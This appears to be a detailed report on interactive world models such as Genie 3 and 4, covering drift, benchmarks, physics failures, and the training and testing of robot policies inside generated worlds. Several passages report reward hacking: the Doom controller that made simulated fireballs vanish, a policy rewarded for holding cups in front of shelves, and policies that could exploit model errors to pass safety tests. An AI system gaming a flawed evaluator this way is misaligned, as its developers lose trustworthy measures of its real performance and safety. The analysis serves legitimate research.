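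Genie 3's frames are much larger, so it almost certainly uses a more efficient method. It might compress frames more, discard most of the old ones, or summarise them. Google hasn't disclosed which.

A conventional game engine hardly has this problem. As Popular AI noted, an engine stores whether a door is locked, and the door stays locked until something changes it, however long the player is away. Developers can also give a generated world a stored 3D model of the scene, which keeps the geometry stable, but Parker-Holder and Fruchter argued that worlds created frame by frame are richer and more dynamic than worlds built this way. 雷峰网 suggested a compromise that keeps recent frames for visual detail and a compact written log for important events. If the log records a door as closed but the model draws it open, the system needs some way to decide which is right.

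### How small errors grow

During training, Genie 1's dynamics model predicts each frame from real earlier frames. During play, it starts from one supplied image and then relies on its own earlier predictions. If it draws the knight's leg slightly blurred, it uses the blurred leg to predict the next frame. The training videos contained few knights with blurred legs, so that prediction is less reliable and may be worse. After enough frames, the leg may merge with the background, and the model will base later frames on that error.

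A simple formula shows why some models fall apart quickly while others last for minutes:

e_{t+1} = k × e_t + d

Here e_t is the error in frame t, d is the new error that each prediction adds, and k is the factor by which each prediction multiplies the old error. If k is below 1, the model partly repairs old mistakes, and if k is above 1, it makes them worse. This formula is much simpler than any real model, but it shows how sensitive the total error is to k. The table gives the total error as a multiple of d, starting from a perfect frame.

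| Carry-over k | After 10 seconds (240 frames) | After one minute (1,440 frames) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 91 | 100 |
| 1.00 | 240 | 1,440 |
| 1.01 | 989 | About 167 million |

In practice, image error has an upper limit, so the last number just means that the scene has collapsed. Halving d, for instance by training a more accurate model, would halve every number in the table but do little for the worst case. Slightly reducing k helps far more, and several remedies for drift can be understood as attempts to do this.

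### Remedies for drift and delay

GameNGen, the system that generated Doom, used one of the simpler remedies in 2024. Its training process added random noise to the past frames and gave the model the amount of noise as an input. The model learned to produce a clean next frame from noisy ones, so it could also correct some of its own mistakes during play.

In 2025 Tianwei Yin and colleagues presented CausVid, which addresses both speed and drift through distillation, in which a smaller or faster "student" model learns to reproduce the results of a slower "teacher". The teacher was a video generator that needed 50 steps and processed the whole clip at once, so later frames could influence earlier ones. The student used only past frames and needed four steps. Training compared the overall range of videos each model produced and did not require the student to copy particular frames. The student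 generated about nine frames per second on a single graphics chip. Because the teacher did not work frame by frame, it did not have the drift that comes from doing so, and the student could not learn that drift from it.

However, distillation can reduce quality, as it did in the real-time version of Genie 2. The clips Google published came from the slower original model.

Xun Huang, who had worked on CausVid, and several colleagues addressed drift more directly with Self Forcing, a method also from 2025. During training, their model generates a short video from its own earlier frames, as it must in use, and the training process scores the whole video. If an early blur ruins later frames, the score drops, so the model learns to avoid such blurs or recover from them. Generating frames in sequence slows training, so the researchers started from an existing video model and used only a few steps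 per frame. The resulting model generated about 17 frames per second on one chip.

CausVid and Self Forcing were designed to generate video from text, so their results don't show how well a model would respond to a player's button presses. The training clips for Self Forcing also lasted only about five seconds. A model can learn to correct the mistakes that appear within five seconds and still drift over several minutes. Google has not revealed whether Genie 3 or Genie 4 uses either method.

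Genie 4 introduced a different kind of correction in 2026. *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move* (Gangwar, 2026) describes how the language model Gemini 3.8 Flash divides a complicated request into steps, checks the frames as Genie 4 generates them, and changes the plan if necessary. This can help keep a long sequence of events on course, such as a character fetching a key before opening a door, but it is less likely to fix a gradual change in the door's shape.

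The supervising model also brings back the problem of delay. In an example from 雷峰网, a simulated motorcycle is approaching a red light and Gemini sends an instruction to slow down. If Gemini takes a second to respond, Genie 4 generates another 24 frames at Genie 3's frame rate, and the motorcycle may already be in the junction. 雷峰网 suggested time-stamping each instruction so the system can discard any that arrive too late. Google hasn't published how it schedules the two models. Hadsell and colleagues still list drift among Genie 4's limitations and warn that it becomes more noticeable in longer sessions and after several complicated edits.

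## How good are these models in late 2026, and where do they fail?

Independent researchers have closely tested Genie 3, the last version Google released before Emulate was founded. Genie 4 appears to be better, but nearly all the public evidence about it comes from Google.

### Three versions compared

Genie 2 produced images at 360p, according to Engadget's *Google DeepMind's Genie 3 can dynamically alter the state*, and people outside Google could not try it (Willison, 2024). Genie 3's images had four times as many pixels, and a small group of academics and creators got access to it in 2025. *Project Genie* (Rivas, Breece and Chambers, 2026) then announced a web app of the same name for American subscribers to Google's paid AI Ultra plan. Google opened the app to Ultra subscribers worldwide in May 2026, according to Engadget's *Project Genie adds Google Street View integration*.

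Genie 4 went to selected testers in October. *Genie 4 is now available* (Rivas and Kumar, 2026) announced its release in Project Genie on 18 November. A day later, Google also offered it to developers for use in their own software. *Genie 4 is now available on the Gemini API* (Google, 2026) gives its resolution as 720p.

| | Genie 2 | Genie 3 | Genie 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | 4 December 2024 | 5 August 2025 | 27 October 2026 |
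| Resolution | 360p | 720p | 720p |
| Frame rate | Below real time at full quality | 24 frames per second | Not stated |
| Memory horizon | About 10 seconds in most cases | About one minute | Reportedly up to two minutes |
| Session length | Up to one minute | A few minutes; 60 seconds in the app at first, later three minutes | Around one minute |
| Sound | None | None | Background sound and speech |
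| Controls | Keyboard and mouse | Navigation controls, with text events in the research version | Keyboard, mouse and live text |
| Who can use it | Google only | Selected testers, then Ultra subscribers | Ultra subscribers and developers |

Press reports often confuse how long a model remembers with how long a session lasts. *DeepMind reveals Genie 3 "world model" that creates real-time interactive simulations* compared Genie 2's memory, which it put at about 10 seconds, with Genie 3's "multiple minutes", which is how long a Genie 3 world stays largely consistent. Parker-Holder and Fruchter say Genie 3's memory is one minute. *Game Worlds on Tap* similarly said Genie 2 could keep scenes consistent for up to a minute, but Engadget called that a theoretical limit and reported that errors often appeared much earlier.

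Because Genie 3 has a one-minute memory, a blue house that a player passes early in a three-minute session may be green two minutes later, even if every frame in between looks good.

Two reported figures for Genie 4 are hard to reconcile. Gangwar reported that it keeps a scene consistent for up to two minutes, double Genie 3's limit, which suggests that the figure measures how long the model remembers a scene. But Hadsell and colleagues put the longest continuous interaction at around a minute. If both are right, users can't test the second minute of memory because the session ends first. The two-minute figure might also describe a version that Google runs internally.

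Genie 4 now has shorter sessions than the older Genie 3. When Genie 4 arrived, Google raised Genie 3's limit in the app from 60 seconds to three minutes, according to overfeed.news' *Google DeepMind releases Genie 4 world model to AI Ultra subscribers* (2026). The original cap was a product choice, since SiliconANGLE (2026) relayed that the underlying model could run for much longer. Genie 4's limit may be a similar choice, made to save computing costs or to end sessions before the picture drifts.

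### Limitations Google admits

In 2025, Parker-Holder and Fruchter listed five limitations of Genie 3. Google still lists four of them for Genie 4: the model struggles with several independent characters in a shared world, can't reproduce real places exactly, often garbles text that wasn't in the original description, and supports only short sessions. Google has added drift and inaccurate sound.

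Agents in Genie 4 have a limited range of actions. Users can type instructions during a session to change the weather, move the camera or add a character, but this doesn't expand what an agent itself can do. Typing "the cup falls off the table" makes the event happen, whereas a robot has to push the cup with a particular force in a particular direction. Parker-Holder and Fruchter drew this distinction for Genie 3's text events. In Google's Genie 4 recordings, users still steer with an ordinary keyboard and mouse.

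Google also says Genie 4 is better at collisions, water and human movement. Its demonstrations support this, but Google chose them and notes on the page that it shortened the sequences. Rivas and colleagues were more specific about faults in the public version of Genie 3. They warned that worlds might not follow real physics and that characters could be hard to control or slow to respond.

### A thousand short walks

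*WorldRoamBench* (Xu, Sui et al., 2026) tested twelve world models on 1,006 cases, of which 648 were for control, 211 for memory and 147 for physics. Each case consisted of a starting image and a fixed series of key presses lasting 10 to 60 seconds. Genie 3 came first overall in first-person view, where the user looks through the character's eyes, but its lead was tiny and its results were uneven.

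| First-person score, out of 100 | Genie 3 | Happy Oyster (Alibaba) | Best of ten open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 70.3 | 68.5 | 69.6 |
| Following the controls | 76.3 | 88.2 | 91.3 |
| Picture quality and stability | 66.2 | 66.5 | 74.4 |
| Physics | 66.7 | 61.4 | 51.5 |
| Mechanics, a part of physics | 61.5 | 45.5 | 7.4 |
| Memory | 72.1 | 58.0 | 66.5 |

In the control test, software estimated the camera's movement from the video and worked out which keys would have produced it. Genie 3's movement matched the pressed keys exactly in 62 per cent of frames, against 91 per cent for LingBot-World, an open model from Ant Group. In another 16 per cent of frames, Genie 3 made the right movement along with an unwanted one, such as turning slightly while walking forward. In the remaining 22 per cent, it did something else. Network delay can't explain much of the mismatch, because each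 clip had at most two key changes and a late response would spoil only a few frames after each.

Genie 3 scored much better, 88.8, on the overall shape of its path. A model can fail to respond to a key press, then overcorrect, and still move in roughly the right direction. Someone walking through a landscape may not notice these errors, but an agent learning what each action does would get many wrong examples.

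For the memory test, the camera went out and came back along the same route. Models seldom return to exactly the same spot, so comparing the first and last pictures would count a steering error as forgetting. Xu and colleagues instead built a 3D reconstruction from each half of the trip and compared the two. Their score combines two numbers:

scene memory = 2 × R × A / (R + A)

R (retention) falls when something from the outward trip is missing on the way back, and A (anti-hallucination) falls when something new has appeared. When R and A differ, the formula gives a score below their ordinary average. A model that kept everything (R = 1) but invented a lot (A = 0.2) would score 0.33 rather than 0.6.

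Genie 3 scored 80.1 on runs of up to 15 seconds, 72.2 on runs of up to 30 seconds, and 61.8 on runs of up to a minute. It led at every length, and the average for all twelve models fell further, from 65.4 to 41.3. Genie 3's score fell even though every run fit within its advertised one-minute memory. That minute is therefore an upper limit, and scenes may change noticeably well before it is reached. Part of the decline may also be due to longer runs covering more ground.

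In the physics cases, the camera or character moved towards walls, ledges, mirrors and shadows. The mechanics cases covered collisions, falling, deforming objects, and clipping, in which a character passes through something solid. Genie 3 passed about three in five first-person mechanics cases, while every open model passed fewer than one in ten. These scores come from a few dozen clips, and the researchers excluded clips in which a model hadn't moved the camera or character properly, so the models weren't all scored on the same cases.

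Several of the researchers work for Alibaba, which makes Happy Oyster, but their first-person ranking reassuringly put Google's Genie 3 ahead of it. In third-person view, where the camera follows a visible character, Happy Oyster won by 70.7 to 61.9 after the researchers multiplied each score by the share of cases in which the character stayed trackable. That adjustment is reasonable, since a game is not much use if its main character disappears, but without it Genie 3 would have led by 73.8 to 73.3.

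Xu and colleagues also recorded Genie 3's output at 20 frames per second, slightly below Google's figure of 24.

### Dominoes, billiards and a racing car

*WorldRoamBench* mostly shows whether a scene looks physically acceptable. In *WMEval*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether scenes develop correctly. They built nine scenes in Unity, a game engine that calculates how objects move. They then gave Unity and each of six world models the same starting picture and equivalent actions, and compared the results. One of the six was Project Genie, which they tested before Genie 4 was added to it.

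In the most revealing scene, a rolling ball has to knock over an object and set off a chain of collisions, like a row of dominoes. Project Genie completed the chain in 3 of 15 runs. An AI judge decided whether each chain was complete. When Hu and colleagues gave it Unity's videos, it passed 13 of 15, so its mistakes explain only a little of Project Genie's shortfall. With so few runs, Project Genie's true success rate could be anywhere from about 4 to 48 per cent. All three successes came from one of the three types of shot, and the chain never finished in the ten runs with a direct or glancing strike.

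Individual stages of the same videos looked fine, and the judge correctly answered 90 per cent of questions about them, such as why the ball had started to move. If each of the four stages independently had a 90 per cent chance of working, about 66 per cent of the chains, or ten of the 15, would finish. The comparison is rough, because being able to answer a question about a stage isn't quite the same as the stage working, but it suggests that the main trouble is carrying the consequences of one event into the next.

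Project Genie also got precise quantities wrong. On a billiard table, its errors in momentum and energy averaged 27 per cent of the highest correct value, compared with about 5 per cent when the same measurement was applied to Unity's own video. A racing car turned as commanded but stopped more than nine metres from where Unity's car did. In an outdoor scene, each shadow looked plausible on its own, but the shadows of different objects implied sun directions 66 degrees apart. Project Genie followed the commanded direction almost perfectly in the domino scene, but in another scene with a rolling ball, its motion pointed more away from the commanded direction than towards it.

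It is unfair to count some of these errors against the world models. A picture of a billiard ball doesn't show the ball's weight or the cloth's friction, so a model can only guess at the momentum that Unity calculates from exact settings. A cascade that stops halfway and shadows that look as if several suns cast them are much harder to excuse. Some of the researchers also work for Unity, whose product served as the standard of correctness. The team released its code, so others can check the comparison.

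### Physical laws or familiar scenes?

Researchers disagree about what causes such failures. A model that has learned that solid objects block each other should apply this to objects it has never encountered, while one that has only learned what usually happens in similar footage may work well for years and then show a forklift driving through a shelf. Ball and Spencer took the optimistic view in the abstract of their NeurIPS talk, crediting Genie 3 with "a rich understanding of the world" and pointing to its water and lighting.

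To distinguish between the two possibilities, Bingyi Kang and colleagues wrote a simple 2D simulator in 2024 in which balls rolled at constant speed, bounced off each other or flew in an arc. They trained video generators on up to three million of its clips. Since they knew the simulator's laws exactly, they could calculate where each ball should be. The generators were almost perfect for speeds and sizes within the training range, and more data helped. Their errors were far larger outside that range, and neither more data nor bigger models fixed them.

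A generator trained on red balls and blue squares tended to turn a blue ball into a blue square. It apparently matched the ball to the most similar training example, giving more weight to colour than to shape. A rule such as "objects keep their shape" would have prevented this mistake.

More encouragingly, the same researchers found that when they tested familiar objects in new combinations, increasing the training scenes from six types to 60 cut the share of physically wrong videos from 67 per cent to 10 per cent. A defender of large world models can argue that internet video contains so many combinations that users will rarely ask for anything truly new. Kang and colleagues' generators were also far smaller than Genie 3 and trained only on cartoon shapes.

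In a study published in 2025, Saman Motamed and colleagues filmed 66 kinds of physical events, gave video generators the opening seconds and compared the continuations with what had happened. The best generator scored about 30 out of 100, and OpenAI's Sora, whose videos looked the most realistic, scored 10. Those generators are now old, but Hu and colleagues' results from 2026 are consistent with the finding that realistic-looking videos can get the physics wrong.

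Quentin Garrido and colleagues at Meta showed that a model can learn some basic physics, including that objects persist, from video alone. Their system, V-JEPA, predicts a compressed description of missing video rather than its pixels. They gave it pairs of clips, one of which showed something impossible, such as an object vanishing while behind a screen, and measured which clip it predicted worse. On one standard test it picked out the impossible clip 98 per cent of the time, while a comparable model trained to predict pixels did little better than chance. The result is less encouraging for models built mainly to produce pictures.

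Xu and colleagues observed that Genie 3 let the viewer pass through walls and other solid objects more often when the first-person view didn't include a held object, such as a cup or a weapon. Describing the viewer as human in the prompt didn't fully solve the problem. The likely reason is that videos with visible hands mostly come from games and body-worn cameras, where walls stop people, while videos without hands include drone flights and free-moving cameras. Xu and colleagues concluded that even leading models may rely partly on such visual associations. They reported no scores, so the observation still needs a proper experiment.

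Genie may still have learned some physical rules, because even a model with roughly correct rules could fail to finish a chain of dominoes as small errors add up. Kang and colleagues could tell the two explanations apart because they had made the training data. Google has not published Genie 3's, so outsiders can't tell which scenes are new to it. On present evidence, Genie 3's physics is most dependable in scenes for which ordinary footage is plentiful, and nobody can predict where it will fail.

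### What a buyer could use today

Genie 4 now appears to offer attractive pictures, sound and a scene that stays consistent for about a minute. That is enough to explore a film set before building it, or to give a class a brief walk through a historical street. Small errors matter little when a person is watching and can start again.

A game studio needs much more, because players expect a button to do the same thing every time, a locked door to stay locked for hours, and friends to be able to join the same world. Genie 3 matched its controls exactly in fewer than two thirds of frames, Genie 4's sessions last about a minute, and Google still considers interaction between several users an unsolved research problem. These limits aren't confined to Google's models. *Towards Interactive Video World Modeling* (2026), a survey of the field, lists control, long-term memory and quick responses as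 the three main technical bottlenecks.

Robotics and disaster simulation, the Genie team's main interests according to heise online, are harder still. Both depend on contact, chains of cause and effect, and situations that seldom appear in ordinary video. Genie 3 either did worst in these areas or has not been properly tested in them. Genie 4 may be considerably better, but a buyer would currently have to rely on Google's claims or run its own tests.

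Open models follow the controls better than Genie 3, so a competent new team can probably achieve good control. Mechanics looks much harder, since Genie 3 scored 61.5 and the best open model scored 7.4. The Emulate founders' old team evidently had something that the makers of open models lacked. It may have been knowledge of how to train such a model, much of which the founders could take with them, or Google's video collection and computing power, which they had to leave behind.

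## Can agents trained or tested in generated worlds be trusted in the real one?

Parker-Holder sees the greatest potential for world models in robotics, but mistakes can also do the most harm there. If a generated mug falls through a generated table, a player can ignore the error, but a robot that has practised on that table may drop a real mug and hurt someone.

Robot makers are interested in generated worlds because practice on hardware is slow. According to World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026), each new task can take a lot of manual work, and failures are slow to find and costly to recover from. The main obstacle is the sim-to-real gap, the loss of performance when a policy trained in simulation runs in the real world.

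### Practice without a robot

Suppose a developer wants a robot arm to put a cup on a shelf, and has recordings of the arm at work with both the camera pictures and the motor commands. Training then goes roughly like this:

1. The developer trains a world model on the recordings.
2. Starting from a real picture of the arm and the cup, the policy picks a command and the world model generates the next picture. The policy picks another command, and so on for a few seconds.
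3. A reward model, usually another neural network, scores the generated video, for example with 1 if the cup ends up on the shelf and 0 if it doesn't.
4. The training algorithm adjusts the policy so that commands from high-scoring attempts become more likely.
5. After many rounds of steps 2 to 4, the developer tries the policy on the real arm.

The arm doesn't move between the last recording and the final test. Researchers call this method training in imagination. *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to Dyna, a 1990 design that mixed real and predicted experience.

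Errors in either the generated images or the reward model's scores can mislead the policy. Timor and colleagues showed that random scoring errors average out over enough attempts, but consistent ones do not. If the reward model regularly scores a cup held in front of the shelf as if it were standing on it, the policy will learn to hold cups in front of shelves.

### How much a small error can cost

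The standard result on prediction errors is the simulation lemma, which dates from 2002. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state it for rewards between 0 and 1:

|V − V̂| ≤ ε_R / (1 − γ) + γ ε_T / (2(1 − γ)²)

V is a policy's value, or expected total reward, in the real environment, and V̂ is its value in the model. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less, so 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of steps that matter. ε_R is the largest error in the predicted reward. ε_T is the largest total error in the predicted probabilities of what happens next, summed over all possible outcomes. If the model shifts 1 per cent of the probability from right outcomes to wrong ones, ε_T is 0.02, because the missing 1 per cent and the surplus 1 per cent both count.

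The lemma's bound multiplies reward errors by the number of steps that matter and prediction errors by roughly the square of that number, so long tasks are much harder to simulate than short ones.

Lobel and Parr found that the lemma exaggerates, because it lets the same probability go astray more than once. They proved a tighter bound, which no one can improve without further assumptions:

|V − V̂| ≤ 1 / (1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R) / (1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2))

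The table gives both bounds for a model with perfect rewards and the 1 per cent prediction error described above. If each step's reward is at most 1, the highest possible value equals the number of steps that matter.

| Discount factor γ | Highest possible value | Original bound on the error | Tight bound on the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.9 (9%) | 0.83 (8%) |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99 (99%) | 49.7 (50%) |
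| 0.997 | 333 | 1,108 (332%) | 256 (77%) |

A model that is 99 per cent right at every step can misjudge a policy by 8 per cent of the maximum over ten steps and by half the maximum over a hundred. At 24 frames per second, a hundred frames last about four seconds.

Training can double the error, because the model may underrate the best policy and also overrate the one that training picks. In the middle row, the chosen policy could fall short of the best one by 99.5 points out of 100.

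These are worst cases, and most models will do far better. Timor and colleagues tested a related bound on 525 small artificial problems, and the typical error was about 65 times smaller than the bound. But in the worst problems the error came within a fraction of a per cent of the bound, and a robot maker can't tell from the formula which kind of problem it has.

No one can measure ε_T for a video model either, since it is the largest error over every situation and action. Developers measure errors on recordings instead. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a second version of the lemma with an extra term for the distance between the policy under test and the policy that collected the data. That term matters because training changes the policy, which may then take the robot into situations the recordings don't cover.

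### Fireballs that never came

Training also pushes the policy toward situations where the model is wrong in the policy's favour. Ha and Schmidhuber's *World Models* (2018) contains the best-known example. In a task from the video game Doom, monsters at the far end of a room shoot fireballs, and the agent has to dodge them for as long as possible. A game lasted at most 2,100 time steps, or about a minute, and an average of 750 steps counted as success.

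An agent that moved at random played 10,000 recorded games. From these, a small world model learned to predict the next frame, in compressed form, and whether the agent would die. A controller with only 1,088 adjustable numbers then trained entirely inside the model.

In early experiments, the controller found a way of moving that stopped the monsters from shooting. When a fireball did begin to form, the controller could move in a way that made it disappear. Neither trick worked in the real game. The controller had access to the world model's internal state as well as its predicted frames, which made such tricks easier to find.

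Ha and Schmidhuber addressed the problem by making the model less predictable, using a setting called temperature that controls how much randomness goes into each predicted frame. They trained a controller at each of five temperatures and then tested each one in the real game.

| Temperature | Average score in the model | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
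| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

The controller that scored highest in the model did worst in the real game, slightly below the 210 scored by an agent that moved at random. At the lowest temperature, the controller didn't need a trick to do well in the model, because the monsters there never fired. Adding randomness to the model helped up to a point, but finding that point required testing in the real game.

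Doom was a toy problem with a very small model, but *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to doubt that better models have outgrown this weakness. It calls a model exploitable if one policy scores higher than another in the model but lower in the real environment, and proves that this is essentially unavoidable when there are many policies to choose from. The proof doesn't show that the mistakes must be large. The paper also identifies a planning horizon short enough to avoid exploitation under a relaxed definition.

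Developers can limit the problem in several ways. *WoVR* (2026), on robots that follow written instructions, shows a model generating a successful grasp where the real robot misses. Its method starts practice at critical moments, such as just before the grasp, so that errors have fewer steps to build up. World-VLA-Loop, a system described in the survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), feeds the updated policy's attempts back into the world model, because a fixed simulator fails most often in situations that only the updated policy reaches.

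### Diamonds in Minecraft

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) shows how far the method has come since Doom. Its agent, Dreamer 4, was given the task of collecting a diamond in Minecraft, which takes an experienced player about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. The agent has to gather wood, make tools, and use them to reach the materials for better ones.

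The team had 2,541 hours of recorded human play and did not let the agent play the game during training. It trained a world model on the recordings, then taught a policy to imitate the players and a reward model to recognise completed tasks. In the last phase, the policy practised inside the world model and was penalised for moving too far from a frozen copy of the imitating policy, to discourage strange behaviour. The researchers also trained the world model's predictions on a representative sample of play, leaving out the extra recordings of successes they used for the policy, because these might have taught it to predict success too often.

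Dreamer 4 then played 1,000 hour-long test games of real Minecraft, each in a new random world. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90 per cent of them and an iron pickaxe in 29 per cent. An agent built on Google's Gemma 3 model, which only imitated human players, made an iron pickaxe in 11 per cent. Dreamer 4 found a diamond in 0.7 per cent of games, or about seven. During the games, it received a fixed sequence of prompts specifying which item to go for next.

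This is good evidence that a policy can improve in a learned world and keep the improvement in the real game. It worked because the world model was accurate about the things that mattered. In a separate test, a person tried 16 tasks inside the model, such as building a wall or riding a boat, and completed 14. The best earlier Minecraft model, the larger version of Oasis, allowed only five. Oasis tended to add whole structures after a player had placed a few blocks, so an agent trained there might learn that placing a few blocks is enough to build a wall.

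But Dreamer 4 covers only one game, was trained on thousands of hours of recordings from it, and has a memory that spans only 9.6 seconds. Hafner and colleagues wrote that broader models such as Genie 3 still had difficulty simulating the precise physics of object interactions, which limited their use for training agents. They could not run their 16 tasks in Genie 3 because it offered only camera movement and a single "interact" button.

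### Practice inside Genie 3

The early demonstrations with SIMA only showed that a trained agent could act in a generated world. In *SIMA 2*, the SIMA Team (2025) had the agent learn there too. SIMA 2 is a version of Google's Gemini that plays 3D games by viewing the screen and using a keyboard and mouse. One Gemini model proposed tasks, SIMA 2 attempted them, and another Gemini model scored video of the attempts from 0 to 100. The team then trained the agent on its own scored attempts.

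They had the agent practice in city scenes from Genie 3 and kept natural landscapes for testing. The agent's scores rose on nearly all the practice tasks, often by 25 points or more, and on most of the test tasks. This is the first direct support for the idea behind Genie.

The evidence is still thin. Most tasks required the agent to find its way to something, such as a red mushroom, so weak collision physics hardly mattered. Genie 3 generated both the practice and test scenes, so an agent that had learned to rely on one of Genie's quirks would still have benefited from it in the tests. Gemini also produced both the training scores and the final scores.

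An experiment in ASKA, a Viking survival game that SIMA 2 had never played, partly avoids the last two problems. The team used the same self-training method in the real game, and the agent went from passing less than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks to passing all of them. Gemini scored those tasks too, but after a longer round of practice the agent also got much further through the game than before and built a shelter within an hour, both of which can be measured without Gemini. The self-training method therefore works in at least one game, but nobody has shown that skills learned in Genie carry over outside it.

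### Results on physical robots

In 2026 several teams trained policies in world models and tested them on real robots. The strongest result comes from *WEVO* (2026), which studied robots that move their whole body while handling objects. *WEVO* used the same real recordings in two ways. One group of policies learned directly from trials on the hardware, while the other practised in a video world model built with those recordings. The model supplied 480 further attempts without moving the robot.

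On three real tasks with 20 trials each, the best policy trained with the world model succeeded 75 per cent of the time, compared with about 48 per cent for learning on the hardware. A difference that large over 60 trials is unlikely to be luck. But the choice of training algorithm mattered a great deal, as another algorithm using the same world model reached only about 52 per cent.

*WEVO* also compares the video model with LEGS, a simulator with better-grounded physics but less faithful images. Training in LEGS made policies worse on the real robot, probably because they learned to rely on details of its images. As policies improved in the video model, they also improved on the robot, while their scores in LEGS stayed level or fell. For this kind of work, a world model with faithful images but imperfect physics was better for training.

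Other teams also found gains. *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026) reports the largest gain over a policy that only imitated people. In *WoVR+* (2026), performance improved on all six tasks after 50 rounds of training with no new robot data. The model in *Physical Canvas* (2026) predicts touch as well as pictures. In *WorldSample* (2026), unlike the rest, the robot keeps practising and the world model adds generated experience to each real attempt.

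| Study | Real tasks | Comparison | Success in the comparison | Success with the world model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *WEVO* | 3 | Learning on the hardware | About 48% | 75% |
| *Achieve What You Imagined* | 4 | Imitation only | 43.4% | 75.1% |
| *WoVR+* | 6 | Imitation only | 39.2% | 55.8% |
| *Physical Canvas*, stronger policy | 4 | Imitation only | 59.1% | 70.8% |
| *WorldSample* | 5 | Learning on the hardware | 56% | 82% |

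These percentages come from different robots and tasks, so they can't be used to rank the methods, but they all show that practice in a world model can help on real hardware. It can't fix a policy that has hardly learned anything, though. A weaker policy in *Physical Canvas* went from 11.2 to 19.1 per cent on average but stayed at zero on two of its four tasks, probably because training has no successes to reinforce when a policy never succeeds.

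*WorldSample* found that its pretrained general video model performed poorly until it was adapted to the team's robot. How closely a model follows commands also matters. *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026) gave two world models the same starting policy and training budget. On four real tasks, policies trained in the model that followed actions more faithfully ended 12 to 24 percentage points ahead. Genie 3 makes the wrong movement in more than a third of frames, which would be a serious fault in a model used to train robots. If Emulate wants to sell to robot makers, it will probably need recordings from their robots as well as a good general model.

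### Choosing the better robot

A developer might also use a world model only for testing, whether to pick the better of two policies, estimate how often a policy will fail, or declare it safe. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) similarly separates a policy's ranking, its predicted success and its risk profile. Ranking policies accurately is much easier than predicting their success or assessing their risk.

*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin et al., 2025), from Google DeepMind's robotics team, is the largest test on real hardware. The team adapted the video generator Veo 2 to predict what a two-armed robot's four cameras would show after each movement. They ran eight versions of a policy on five kinds of task, with 80 combinations of scene and instruction, both in the simulator and on the robot. Including later experiments, the study used more than 1,600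 real trials. People watched the generated videos and marked each attempt as a success or failure.

The simulator ranked the eight versions accurately, but the success rates it predicted were lower than the real ones. When the researchers edited in a new background, a soft toy or an unfamiliar object, the simulator correctly predicted which changes would reduce performance most. The videos also showed why one policy failed with new objects. When told to pick up a pink brush, it reached for a familiar banana.

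*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports an even closer match. Six policies each went through the same 90 real sessions, and the correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.983, where 1 is a perfect straight line. That test may have been easier because the model received each session's sequence of actions in advance, apparently from the real runs, and those actions can reveal what happened. For instance, a second attempt at a grasp suggests that the first one failed.

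Together, these studies support using world models to rank policies on short tasks like the ones in their training data. A laboratory with twenty versions of a policy could use such a ranking to discard most of them before testing any on a robot.

### Estimating how often it will fail

A simulator can rank policies perfectly and still get their failure rates badly wrong. If three policies succeed 60, 70 and 80 per cent of the time in the real world and the simulator gives them 40, 50 and 60, the order is right and the correlation is 1. But the simulator puts the best policy's failure rate at 40 per cent, twice the real rate of 20 per cent.

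Developers can't simply correct for this, because simulators err by different amounts and in different directions. The Veo simulator underrated policies. *PrimeSim* (2026) includes a publicly available video model that underrated the three best of eight policies by 12 to 18 percentage points. *DreamTrue* (2026), by contrast, describes a model that turned failed grasps into successes. A policy that never succeeded in reality would have scored about 9 per cent in simulation, according to the line that best fits its results.

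Better training reduces these errors. *PrimeSim*'s own model ranked all eight policies correctly, with an average error of 2.8 points, and *DreamTrue*'s method cut the average error from 12.9 to 7.1 points. Both papers compared their models with conventional simulators, so these figures don't measure how well the results transfer to real hardware.

An error of 2.8 points is very good for assessing a policy that fails a third of the time, but far too large for assessing one that fails once in a thousand attempts, which is closer to what people would expect of a machine in their kitchen. None of these experiments involved policies anywhere near that reliable.

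A world model can also get the overall failure rate right but the kinds of failure wrong. *WorldFailBench* (2026) compares seven world models with a reference simulator and records the stage of a task at which each failure happens. On average, the models' figures for particular failures were off by 16 to 33 percentage points. The kind of failure matters more for safety than the overall rate, because a robot that drops a knife is a much bigger problem than one that fails to pick it up.

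### Finding dangers and proving their absence

The most persuasive safety result in the Veo study came from a search for scenes in which the robot would act unsafely. Choromanski and colleagues edited hazards into pictures of the robot's table and used Gemini to keep only scenes in which the danger depended on both the picture and the instruction. They then ran a policy in the simulator. When told to grab a red block quickly, the simulated robot touched a person's hand on the way. When told to close a laptop, it closed it on a pair of scissors. The researchers rebuilt these scenes with real props, and the real robot behaved in the same unsafe ways.

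Doing this search on hardware would have meant putting people's hands near a robot whose behavior was unknown. A false alarm in the simulator does little harm because somebody can check it with props, so the simulator can be worth using even if it is sometimes wrong.

A test that finds no dangers is informative only if the simulator is accurate. The team described individual cases but did not report how many dangers the simulator missed. It listed contact with small objects as a weakness, and in one example a new object appeared while the gripper was handling another. Each run lasted only eight seconds, too short for a pan left on a hot stove to catch fire.

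More simulation can't make up for differences between a world model and the real world. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a robot fails less than once in 10,000 attempts, a tester needs about 30,000 attempts in a row without a failure. Running that many is far more manageable in a world model than on hardware, but even a million simulated attempts would give a precise failure rate only for the world model, which may differ from the real world in ways that affect whether the robot fails. Training and testing in the same world model would make the test less reliable, because a policy that had learned to exploit the model's errors would exploit them again to pass.

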